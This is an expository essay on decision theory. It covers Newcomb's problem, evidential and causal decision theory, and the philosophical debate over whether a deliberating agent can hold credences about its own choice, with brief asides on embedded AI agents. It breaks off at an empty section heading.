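# Can an agent predict its own choice? Self-knowledge, its limits and Newcomb's problem

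## Newcomb's problem and three kinds of self-knowledge

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options based on what it believes and wants, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most of an agent's beliefs are about the world around it, but the agent is also part of that world, and a thorough reasoner may ask what it is about to do. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an agent can have a belief about what it will choose while it is still choosing. Researchers who study artificial reasoners have faced a more technical version of the question, because a program can read its own code.

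Whether an agent can predict its own choice usually matters little, but in Newcomb's problem a million dollars depends on it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and it has been the standard test case since the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

### The problem and its two standard calculations

You face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and you keep what is inside. Earlier, a predictor studied you and forecast your choice. In this report, a predictor is a person or system other than the agent that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. Here, the predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. You know all of this except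 the forecast, and nothing you do now can change what the boxes hold.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked his readers to have "enormous confidence" in the predictor but gave no figure for its accuracy. Later works, including *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), give figures. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of people who one-box and 99% of people who two-box. Both rates matter because, if 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor could be right 99% of the time by forecasting two-boxing for everyone, and its forecasts would have no connection with anyone's choice.

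Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. To apply it, you weight each outcome by its probability given the act:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were far less accurate. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates the expected value of each choice for a predictor with accuracy R. One-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is better whenever R is above 0.5005, which is only just better than a coin toss. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes against a predictor who was right 60% of the time, but Neal thinks that many people would still take one.

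Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Your choice cannot cause a forecast that somebody has already made. So let p be your probability that the opaque box is full, and use the same p for both acts:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

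Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of p, so a follower of CDT can choose without settling what p is or forming any view about the forecast or herself. This holds only in problems where one option is better in every state of the world. In other problems, she has to assign a value to p, and her opinion about what she will choose can affect that value.

Each side has an argument that its supporters find nearly decisive. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers answer with a thought experiment, which Schwarz describes in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. They imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to be as rich as possible. She will advise you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. You know her advice without hearing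 it, so two-boxers conclude that you should follow it. Schwarz also reports their reply to the one-boxers' argument, which is that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket won't make anyone rich. Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

The agent's self-knowledge bears on whether 0.99 is the right probability to use. That figure is a frequency among people in general, while EDT calls for your own probability that the predictor is right, given your act and everything else you know, including what you know about yourself. Neal makes it an explicit condition of the problem that nothing you know should move this probability away from the general figure. If you have learned some fact about your own character that the predictor also used, the condition may fail, and the expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000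 may not apply to you.

### Act, type and procedure

An agent might know in advance which act it will take. It might know its decision type, a lasting disposition that makes one choice likely, such as being a one-boxer. Or it might know its decision procedure, the method by which it turns information into a choice. People easily infer one from another ("I'm a one-boxer, so I'll take one box"), but the inference can fail in several ways.

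A person can know her type and still choose differently than she predicted. White (2020), in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, describes a friend who has come into some money and announces that he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only predicting what anyone who knows him would predict. White thinks something is wrong with this attitude, because the friend is speculating about a choice that is his to make. The prediction may rest on excellent evidence about his type, but he could still decide to save the money.

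The gambler might say that he doesn't know himself well enough, but Neal describes a case in which knowing oneself better wouldn't help. Suppose that half of all participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, each using a random device that nobody can forecast. A predictor who sorts the two groups perfectly and forecasts the likelier act for each will be right 80% of the time. A woman who knows that she belongs to the 0.8 group can work out that the predictor forecast one-boxing and that the million is in the opaque box. She still has a one in five chance of taking both boxes. Her knowledge also changes the EDT calculation. The opaque box is full whichever act she performs, so one-boxing now brings her $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. Few people choose at random, though, and it is much harder to say whether someone who simply thinks the problem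 through could reach a similar position. Much of the dispute over EDT depends on the answer.

Being the one-boxing type can also be rational even if the act of one-boxing is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a way of partly reconciling the two camps: it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, because the disposition will prompt a favourable forecast, but irrational to one-box once the money is in place. A causal decision theorist who accepts this would want to have the disposition but act against it on this one occasion.

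Knowing the procedure is different again. Neal mentions a person who resolves to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She knows her rule completely, and she knows her phone number. Until she does the addition she has no idea what she is going to do. (For 555-0134 the sum is 23, so she takes both.)

The gap is wider for programs. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. You have your own source code S and a string X that holds all your memories and sensory data, and you must choose an output Y. You still have to choose even though you have the code. Dai remarks that "Run S" is no answer, because the question is what S should be in the first place. *Controlling Constant Programs*, an essay in the same line of work, adds that a program may fully determine its output without the agent being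 able to figure out what that output is. The agent can derive new logical facts from those it already has, but it may not be able to derive the one it wants.

Knowing only the name of its decision procedure helps an agent even less in predicting its choice. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses separate variables for an agent's decision theory, its model of the world and its act. The theory and the model together determine the act. So to infer its act from the fact that it follows EDT, an agent must also use its beliefs and calculate which act maximizes expected utility.

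Someone who overhears a very reliable predictor's forecast may also have good grounds to expect that she will one-box without knowing why she will. But people most commonly know what they will do because they have decided to do it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) defends the idea that a decision is itself a view of the future, and that we are entitled to that view by default, without first gathering evidence that we do what we decide to do. Hardly anyone denies that people can know what they will do in this sense. The dispute is about whether an agent can even have a probability for each of its options (its act credences) before it decides.

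### Logical omniscience

An ideal Bayesian agent that knows its decision procedure also knows what it will do. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every claim it can consider and revises these probabilities by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. The ideal agent is also logically omniscient, meaning that it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, however long the proof. This idealization is hard to avoid. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) note in *Logical Induction*, citing I. J. Good and Clark Glymour, that only a logically omniscient agent can have probabilities that both cohere and obey Bayes' theorem.

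If such an agent has its own source code, it is certain that it runs program S. It is also certain of the input X that S will receive. If S involves no chance, then "S, given X, returns *one box*" is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, of the same sort as 17 × 23 = 391. A logically omniscient agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so it gives probability 1 to the act it will take, and 0 to the other, before it has compared them. This is especially awkward for EDT, which requires a probability conditional on each act, because the usual definition of conditional probability gives no value when the condition has probability 0.

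No real agent is like this. A person or a machine can be sure of a description of the world, even one that fits only one possible world, and still be unsure of most of what follows from it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this state logical uncertainty in *Embedded Agency*. The woman with the phone number is a small example. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that giving up logical omniscience does not remove the difficulty, since a limited reasoner may still happen to derive its own act. Some of these derivations are short. Most people offered a choice between $5 and $10, for example, know which they will take.

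### Agents outside and inside their world

Theorists worked for a long time with agents that had no need to think about themselves. Demski and Garrabrant attribute this to the standard models, which put the agent outside its world, and they illustrate the point with two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, so even if he is unsure which game he is playing, he knows how any given game would respond to a given sequence of buttons. He doesn't appear in the game, so he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging and concentrate on finding the best buttons to press. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate,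 but no computer could run AIXI itself, so it has more computational power than any environment it considers.

Emmy is an embedded agent. She is part of the world she reasons about and tries to improve, made of the same kind of parts and smaller than the whole. She has no controller, and nothing marks the boundary between her and her surroundings. She can't hold a complete model of her world, because it would have to include a model of Emmy as big as Emmy. The act she ends up taking is also a fact about the environment, which she can investigate like any other. But since she will take only one act, Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it even means for her to choose an act that is better than the rest.

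Newcomb's problem arises for Emmy because others can inspect her brain or code, and the world may also contain copies of her, or models of her good enough to forecast what she will do. A game might guess Alexei's next move from his earlier ones, but nothing inside the game could examine him. When Emmy learns something about herself, she also learns about her copies and the models of her. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* makes this point about an agent that knows it is an expected-utility maximizer. This knowledge bears on the agent's own future acts, on how many such maximizers there are in the world, and on how its clones will behave. Emmy's self-knowledge likewise bears on what a predictor has forecast about her.

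### Four views and three points of dispute

Emmy is embedded, isn't logically omniscient, and hasn't yet decided. There are four main views of what she can know about her choice.

- Deliberation excludes self-prediction: an agent cannot coherently assign probabilities to the very options it is choosing among, as Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, maintains.
- Deliberation needs self-prediction: an agent without beliefs about its own coming acts could not deliberate as a free agent does.
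- Self-knowledge must be limited by design: an agent can know too much about its own choice for its own good, as in the five-and-ten problem, where a program that reasons about itself takes $5 in preference to $10, and so its builders should keep it uncertain.
- Self-knowledge can be learned: an agent can form a self-model, a set of beliefs that predicts its own actions, from experience, much as it learns anything else.

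The views part on three points.

- Can an agent find out its decision type early enough to use the knowledge in the choice at hand?
- Is complete self-prediction possible at all, for an agent that must fit the prediction inside itself and may react to it?
- What, if anything, can an outside predictor know about the choice that the agent cannot?

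## The view that deliberation excludes self-prediction

Some philosophers hold that a diner choosing between red and white wine can't sensibly say how likely she is to order the red, at least while she is still making up her mind. She can still say how likely it is to rain tonight or how likely her companion is to order the fish. Wolfgang Spohn, one of the first to argue for this view, wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), quotes the remark and says he doesn't find it absurd. Isaac Levi, the view's best-known defender, gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

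### The weak and the strong thesis

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz separates two claims that the slogan covers. According to the weak thesis, an agent does not give probability 0 or 1 to any of the options she is choosing among. So the diner can't be certain that she will order the red, or certain that she won't. According to the strong thesis, she has no act credences at all, which rules out a probability of 0.7 as well as certainty.

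Levi accepts a version of each claim but thinks that the weak one, as Rabinowicz words it, is false for trivial reasons. The diner may be certain that she will order one of the wines on the list, and she then gives probability 1 to a prediction about her choice. Probability 0 also differs from impossibility. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but it is logically possible that it won't. Similarly, an agent choosing among infinitely many equally likely options could give each of them probability 0 and still think that she might take any of them. Levi's weak thesis is therefore that the agent should regard every option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out.

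Both claims concern only the choice the agent is making now. Levi allows her to assign probabilities to her own later choices, and allows other people to assign probabilities to this one. She may also have probabilities conditional on her acts, such as the probability of a headache if she orders the red.

Even so, the strong thesis reaches further than it first appears. Suppose that a woman facing Newcomb's boxes thinks the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if she takes one box and 1% likely to be full if she takes both. If she also has an overall probability that the box is full, her act credence follows by arithmetic:

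P(one-box) = (P(full) − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01)

If an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks the box is 30% likely to be full, she is committed to thinking she is about 30% likely to take one box. Rabinowicz notes that Levi and Spohn both extend the strong thesis to events like this, whose probabilities commit her to a probability for her own choice. They must therefore say that she assigns no probability to the box being full, even though the predictor has already filled it or left it empty.

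### Levi's betting argument

Many philosophers measure credences by bets. Suppose you would pay up to $90 for a ticket that pays $200 if it rains, and would also sell such a ticket for $90. Your betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, which on this approach is also your credence in rain. Levi considers tickets that pay out on the agent's own act.

Suppose act *a* is worth 10 units of utility to an agent and act *b* is worth 6. While she is deciding, someone offers her a bet at price P that pays 5 units if she does *a* and nothing if she does *b*. She chooses both the act and whether to take the bet, so she now has four options.

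| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Do *a* | 15 − P | 10 |
| Do *b* | 6 − P | 6 |

At any price below 5, her best option is to do *a* and take the bet. At exactly 5, taking the bet and doing *a* leaves her as well off as doing *a* without the bet, and still better off than doing *b*. Above 5 she should refuse. So she should pay up to 5 units for a bet that pays 5, which makes her betting rate for *a* equal to 1. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will do *a*. Levi adds that this certainty is absolute, because the fair price is the whole stake, not the stake minus some tiny amount.

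The weak thesis applies here. If she is certain that she will do *a*, then *b* is not a serious possibility for her, so *a* is the only option she has left. The same thing happens with more options. If *a* and *b* are equally good and *c* is worse, she should pay the full stake for a bet that she will do either *a* or *b*, and *c* is no longer an option for her.

Rules of rational choice are supposed to separate the options an agent may choose (the "admissible" ones) from those she may not. If Levi's reasoning is right, an agent whose act credences are betting rates never has an inadmissible option, so the rules exclude nothing. Levi doesn't find this result contradictory, since a person can regard herself as having no choice. But he thinks it would leave no substantial theory of rational choice, and he gives up act credences to avoid it.

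The argument therefore assumes that credences are betting rates, that an option must be a serious possibility, and that the rules of choice sometimes exclude an option. It also starts with an agent who already prefers *a* to *b*, and so has done most of her deliberating. The argument has much less force for someone who hasn't yet worked out which option is better, and that is the person who would most naturally say she is 70% likely to do *a*.

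### Whether act credences do any work

Spohn also argued from bets, but he concluded that the agent has no betting rate for her acts at all. Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument with an example in which act B is better than act A by 4 units. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 has a net gain of 5, which exceeds B's advantage, so she should take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 gains her only 2, so she should refuse it. Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, two thirds. Since her willingness to bet depends on the gain rather than the ratio, no ratio can count as her betting rate. Rabinowicz objects that she should take the more generous bet only if she is certain that she would then do A. That requires certainty about her own rationality, which conflicts with the weak thesis whenever she can work out what is rational.

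Spohn also has a simpler argument, which he has suggested makes the strong thesis so intuitive. An agent considers what each act would lead to and how much she would like the results, then takes the act she likes best, however likely she was to take it. For example, the EDT calculation for Newcomb's problem uses the probability of each forecast given each act to get $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. It doesn't use the probability that the agent will one-box. Neither her choices nor her preferences would reveal such a probability, so Spohn sees no sense in attributing one to her.

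Rabinowicz answers that a useless belief may still be harmless. Suppose an agent had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today. She still has that evidence when she starts to deliberate, and she has no obvious reason to discard the probability she based on it. He also thinks that act credences can be useful. If an option looks unattractive and she thinks she is very unlikely to choose it, she can skip examining it closely. Her act credences also change as she leans one way or the other, and these changes may in turn affect her choice.

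Spohn replied privately that these uses belong to a theory of how people deliberate, which decision theory is not. This is a fair defence of leaving act credences out of decision theory, but it doesn't show that a deliberating agent lacks them. Hájek borrows a comparison from the philosopher Edward Elliott. On the orthodox view, how much an agent wants an event outside her control to happen has no bearing on which act she should choose, but nobody infers from this that she has no preference about the event.

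The economist Itzhak Gilboa reached a related conclusion from game theory in *Can Free Choice Be Known?* (1999). In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are rational and identical, each may reason that they will choose alike and conclude that she should cooperate. Gilboa argues that this example points to a possible inconsistency in the standard ways of modelling knowledge and decision. He advises theorists who formalize choice and rationality not to assume that an agent knows her own choice.

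Rabinowicz describes how game theorists can introduce such knowledge without meaning to. They often assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each player then knows that she herself is rational. If she can also identify the rational solutions of the game, she knows that she won't take any option outside them, which violates the weak thesis. Rabinowicz thinks that theorists can usually avoid this without losing much by assuming only that each player believes the *others* to be rational. Gilboa's warning is easier to accept than Levi's thesis, because a theorist can leave self-knowledge out of a model without claiming that no rational agent could have it.

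### Whether the agent can value the bet on its own

Levi's argument establishes that the agent should be willing to do *a* and take the bet together. Rabinowicz objects that a betting rate should measure how she values the bet on its own. Suppose she is 90% confident that she will do *a*, and the bet costs 5 and pays 5 if she does *a*. She can't gain from it and has a 10% chance of losing 5, so by itself the bet is worth −0.5 to her. She should refuse it, even though doing *a* and taking the bet would be as good as doing *a* alone. Rabinowicz compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but if he is unsure whether he will swerve, he should not accelerate.

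Levi replies that this example differs from the situation in his argument, where the agent chooses from a list of combined options, such as "do *a* and take the bet". Calling something an option presupposes that she will carry it out if she chooses it, so she can't doubt that she will do *a* if she chooses that combination. She could value the bet on its own only if her sole decision were whether to accept it, and *a* or *b* happened outside her control. Levi agrees that she could then have an ordinary credence about which of them will happen, but she wouldn't be deliberating between *a* and *b*, so deliberation wouldn't exclude the prediction.

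Levi seems to be right about the combined options. His reply also shows why the price she would pay is a poor measure of belief. She will pay the whole stake because she can make sure she wins, however unsure she was a moment earlier about what she would do. Rabinowicz concedes that an agent has no betting rates for the options she is choosing among, since the offer of a bet changes how likely she is to take them. He concludes that credences need not match betting rates. Hájek agrees and gives the example of a man who is almost sure that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If someone offers him a million dollars for falling asleep, he can picture himself still awake at five in the morning, and his confidence drops sharply.

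Rabinowicz also tries to design a bet that would not affect the agent's motives. The agent commits herself to a price without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. If she has no idea which it will be, the commitment gives her no reason to favour either act. Suppose her act credence for *a* is 0.7 and the bet pays 10 if she does *a*. At a price of 6, buying is worth +1 to her and selling is worth −1. At a price of 7, both are worth 0. If she judges a commitment by its worst case, she will accept only a price of 7, and so reveal her credence. Rabinowicz admits that this would hardly ever work in practice, because any inkling about which side she will be on gives her a motive to do *a* or to avoid it. The method also depends on a disputed rule for choosing under uncertainty, and under Levi's own rule she should refuse the commitment even at 7. Still, it shows that an act credence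 could be linked to some betting behaviour, if only in very artificial conditions.

Rabinowicz had taken Levi and Spohn to be arguing that act credences are incoherent. Levi replies that he never meant this. He concedes that an agent could assign probabilities to her options while deliberating, but says they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". He holds that she must not use them to calculate expected values, and he thinks a probability with no such use isn't worth having. This concession matters more than the details of the bets. In this form, the strong thesis is a recommendation to leave act credences out, and it doesn't show that an agent who has them has made a mistake in her probabilities.

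### Hájek's objections

Hájek thinks that leaving them out would be a mistake, because the resulting gaps would disrupt the rest of an agent's beliefs. Bayesians hold that she should revise her credences by conditionalization, which means that when she learns some evidence, her new credence in any claim should equal her old credence in it given that evidence. Suppose that in the afternoon the diner thinks she is 50% likely to have red wine with dinner. At seven o'clock she opens the wine list and begins to deliberate. According to the strong thesis, her credence then vanishes and comes back when she has decided. But she learned nothing from opening the list that bears on whether she will have red wine, so conditionalization can't explain why her credence vanished.

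A similar problem arises with the Reflection Principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It requires your current credence in a claim to equal the credence you expect to have in it later. If the diner knows in the afternoon that she will be deliberating at seven, she expects to have no credence then about what she will choose. The principle would seem to forbid her from having one now, although Levi sees nothing wrong with predicting a later choice.

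The gaps also extend to claims about other people. Hájek imagines deliberating about whether to take a holiday in Italy or in Iraq, while believing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence about going to Iraq, he can have none about whether his wife will be worried. Levi and Spohn can accept this, as they accept that the woman in Newcomb's problem has no credence about the box, but then a deliberating person has no opinion on many everyday matters.

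Hájek also objects to Huw Price's argument that, from the agent's own point of view, there is no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek thinks she has plenty, including her past choices and the choices of people like her. She also has evidence that no onlooker has, such as a slight leaning towards the red wine that only she can detect. It would be odd if the waiter could have a credence about her order and she couldn't, when she knows everything he knows and more.

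Hájek then challenges the premises of Levi's argument one by one. A rational agent needn't be certain that she is rational, since her evidence for this is never conclusive. Even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not know *which* choice is rational, because she often deliberates to find that out. Levi might answer that an ideally rational agent sees the best option immediately. But then she has no need to deliberate, and Hájek suggests that the slogan should be "rationality crowds out deliberation". This is the problem of logical omniscience again, and the interesting cases concern agents who aren't logically omniscient.

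Hájek also questions Levi's use of "option". In ordinary speech, an option is something you are able to do, and you can be certain that you will order the red wine while still being able to order the white. If ability is enough, *b* remains an option for an agent who is sure that she will do *a*, so the rules of choice still have something to exclude. Levi's use of the word looks like the weakest point in his argument. Rabinowicz calls it controversial and grants it only for the sake of argument.

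### Suspended credences and transparency

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the crowding-out thesis against Hájek, who calls it the DARC thesis, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". They begin with gaps in an agent's credences, which they think are common and harmless. After a wrong turn, for example, a satellite navigation system has no route to offer until it finishes recalculating. Their main example is a detective called Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something relevant, and she is now working out what it implies. It would be misleading to report that she is still 75% confident, because she has suspended that credence and hasn't yet reached a new one.

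Marple's gap conflicts with conditionalization and Reflection just as the diner's does. Her credence disappears at lunch and returns at tea, and if she knew in the morning that this would happen, a literal reading of Reflection would have left her without a credence then too. Liu and Price conclude that the literal reading is at fault because it ignores the time real reasoners take to update. They treat deliberation as a way of updating one's view of what one will do. The comparison also helps with the better-informed agent. Marple knows more than the local constable, which is why she is reconsidering while his opinion stays fixed.

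This largely answers the claim that gaps in credence would be a disaster for Bayesian theory, but it does less to show that deliberation must produce them. Marple suspended her credence because she had new evidence, whereas the diner has only opened a wine list. A faster thinker than Marple would also have a shorter gap, and Liu and Price accept that thinking faster could in principle eliminate such gaps. They illustrate the point with two imaginary machines that move left or right at random. One tosses an internal coin and can estimate its own next move while the coin is in the air. The other has to unplug its processor and toss that, so it can't estimate anything until the toss is over. Humans might resemble either machine, and only psychology could settle which.

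Liu and Price draw a deeper reason from what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your state of mind. The question about your belief is transparent because you answer it by answering a question about the weather. Richard Moran, whose book they use, distinguishes this from the theoretical way of finding out what someone believes, which is to collect evidence about them. That is how you would find out what another person believes, or what you believed last year. He thinks the same holds for action. A person who is free to choose answers "What am I going to do?" by considering what there is most reason to do, and she knows the answer because she has decided.

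Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He keeps predicting that he will order toast and then not ordering it. One day, exasperated, she asks whether he will have toast this morning and whether he *expects* to order it this morning. He can't treat the second question as separate from the first, because while he is deciding, he can only answer it by deciding whether to have toast. Liu and Price take the sound core of the crowding-out thesis to be that an agent who is making up her mind can't at the same time settle what she will do by treating herself as an object of study.

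The argument answers Hájek's point about evidence. The diner's private leaning towards the red may be excellent evidence for a psychologist, but it doesn't settle whether she should order the red, because she can still ask whether the leaning is a good one to follow. However, the argument doesn't show that she has no opinion about what she will do. Liu and Price allow her a credence that comes from earlier or tentative deliberation. They exclude only a credence that, while deciding, she bases on evidence about herself as an observer would.

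Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks that even this kind of credence is possible, but that relying on it can be a mistake. She borrows an example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which someone who has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions is considering running a marathon. In a second version, she is sure to keep up the training but has only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but the runner should regard them differently, because only the training is up to her. If she treats her record like the odds of a lottery, she may well bring about her own failure. But she shouldn't ignore the record either. A smoker who disregards how hard it is to quit may try to do it alone in a stressful month, and fail for that reason. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't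 rule it out.

Her cases show that evidence about oneself can improve a decision, but they don't quite refute Levi. Whether the runner keeps training depends on choices she will make months from now, and Levi lets her predict those. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who founded the betting approach to credence, made the same distinction in 1929. He thought a person could treat "Shall I be able to keep it up?" as a factual question, but only by dissociating herself from her future self.

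### How much of the dispute is about words

The companion paper *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) argues that many of the disagreements are terminological. Liu and Price picture Ramsey's model of an agent as a bank of switches. Each switch accepts or declines a gamble, and the pattern of settings reveals the agent's credences. Adding a gamble on whether she will turn on one of these switches merely attaches an extra reward to that switch, and her response reveals nothing about how likely she thought she was to turn it on. So if a credence is by definition whatever Ramsey's gambles reveal, an agent has no credences about her present acts.

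But the model is easy to change. Liu and Price imagine an agent who carries a digital assistant that estimates what he is about to do. If the assistant's estimates count as part of his state of mind, he has act credences after all. They find a less trivial difference of the same kind between Levi and James Joyce, a critic of the thesis. Joyce counts partly formed intentions as beliefs, while Ramsey would put them in a separate category.

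They are probably right about much of the literature. Levi says that act credences are possible but idle, and Rabinowicz says that they exist but aren't betting rates, so the two differ mainly over whether an idle probability counts as a credence. Hájek thinks the main function of a credence is to record uncertainty, and by that standard the diner plainly has one. The arguments support the claim that "probably the red" is no reason to order the red and that she can't use it in place of a decision, but they don't establish that she would be irrational to say it while still looking at the list.

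The dispute is harder to treat as verbal in Newcomb's problem, because act credences affect what an agent can calculate. Levi denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. On his description, we know how likely people are to choose an option given that the predictor forecast it. An agent who wants to apply EDT needs the reverse, the probability of the forecast given her choice, and to calculate it she needs a probability for each forecast. Suppose that 99% of forecasts of each kind come true. If she thinks the two forecasts equally likely, then the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, given that she one-boxes, is 99%. If she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the forecast is one-boxing, that probability is 50%. Either way, her probabilities for the forecasts imply a probability that she will one-box (50% and about 2% respectively), which the strong thesis rules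 out.

One can avoid this difficulty by instead stating the predictor's accuracy as a success rate among people who one-box and among people who two-box. These are the probabilities EDT needs, and the agent can use them to calculate expected values of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing without any act credence. Levi himself accepts theories that value an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option. The agent's other beliefs could still commit her to an act credence, however, because Rabinowicz shows that conditional probabilities in both directions together fix the unconditional ones. If she thinks that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and also that 99% of each kind of forecast come true, she is committed to an act credence of exactly 0.5.

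The strong thesis is a bigger problem for CDT than for EDT. A causal decision theorist can ignore the probability that Newcomb's opaque box is full, but in problems where neither act is better in every state of the world, she needs a probability for each state. Hájek points out that if she takes the states to be correlated with her acts, as she would with a good predictor, she can't have those probabilities without also having credences about her acts. If she also accepts the strong thesis, she can't work out which act has the better expected effects.

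## The view that deliberation needs self-prediction

James Joyce, who defends CDT, thinks that a deliberating agent should keep her act credences. In a 2002 reply to Levi, who said that deliberation crowds out self-prediction, Joyce argued that nobody could deliberate as a free agent without beliefs about her own acts.

### Joyce's argument from control

Joyce agrees with Levi and Spohn that an act's probability should not enter the calculation of that act's expected utility or any other's. He thinks it absurd to reason "I will probably order the red, so I should order the red", and he calls act credences "a kind of epiphenomena", which is almost Levi's phrase for them. But he thinks Levi's bets show only that act credences are hard to measure. He holds that we need them to explain how a person brings about an act on purpose, although they do nothing to justify the act.

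Joyce, in an argument that Liu and Price quote at length, separates an act from the decision to perform it. If the diner regards her order as up to her, she must believe that deciding on the red would lead her to order it and that deciding against it would lead her not to. Joyce calls this condition Efficacy. Her probability of ordering the red is then 1 given that she decides on it, and 0 given that she decides against it.

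The second part of the argument is a model of how people make up their minds. While the diner thinks the two wines equally good, she is equally confident of deciding on either. If the red begins to look better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and once she is certain, she has decided. So at each moment she has a credence about her decision and, by Efficacy, the same credence about her act. If she is 70% confident that she will decide on the red, she must be 70% confident that she will order it.

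Efficacy contributes little to Joyce's argument. Liu and Price point out that a person can have a probability for one thing given another without having any probability for the other, as Ramsey held. The diner could be certain that she will order whatever she decides on, yet have no opinion about what she will decide. The argument therefore depends on the model, which Joyce takes largely from the philosopher David Velleman. According to Velleman, an intention is partly a belief about what one will do. Someone who thinks that intentions and beliefs are different states can accept everything Joyce says about control and still do without act credences.

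Joyce also raises a difficulty for his own view. Suppose the diner is certain she will order the white, then reconsiders and becomes certain she will order the red. She has reversed her belief about the future without learning anything new about the world. Changing most beliefs this way would be wishful thinking. Joyce answers that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling under the right conditions. Velleman says that people have "epistemic freedom" about such beliefs. If believing that she will order the red would make it true, and believing that she won't would make that true, the diner may believe either, because her evidence will support whichever belief she adopts.

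### The Evidential Autonomy Thesis

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, concludes that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. He bases this on what he calls the Evidential Autonomy Thesis, which holds that an agent who regards herself as free may, while she deliberates, set aside any evidence about what she is likely to do. Even if the diner has ordered white wine on each of her last forty visits, she needn't be confident that she will order it tonight.

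The thesis covers only acts that the agent is deliberating about now and that depend on nothing except her decision, so the marathon runner can't use it to become sure that she will keep up her training.

Liu and Price think this restates the crowding-out thesis. Levi denies that a deliberating agent can predict her act from ordinary evidence about herself, and Joyce agrees that such evidence doesn't bind her. They disagree about whether the intention she reaches by deliberating already includes a belief. Joyce thinks it does. For Ramsey, a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas an intention is supposed to make the world fit it, so the diner's intention to order the red only gives her evidence that she will.

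Liu and Price also question whether self-fulfilling beliefs can explain the thesis. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up will be true because it landed that way. But nobody estimating the result beforehand may ignore evidence that the coin is biased. Similarly, the diner's final belief will be true whichever it is, but that doesn't explain why she may disregard her forty glasses of white before she reaches it. Liu and Price explain this by transparency, meaning that she settles what she will do by considering what to do. They add that Joyce's claim that the diner *may* set the evidence aside is too weak, since in deliberating she has stopped treating the question as one for evidence.

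The coin is a good objection, and the two sides agree about where a decision comes from. But Joyce's account also concerns what an agent may do with an act credence once she has it. When she finds herself leaning towards one option, she learns something that may bear on matters other than her choice. Liu and Price accept that someone who deliberates in several steps can have a credence between the steps, based on the intention she has partly formed, but they don't discuss what she could use it for.

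### Other uses for act credences

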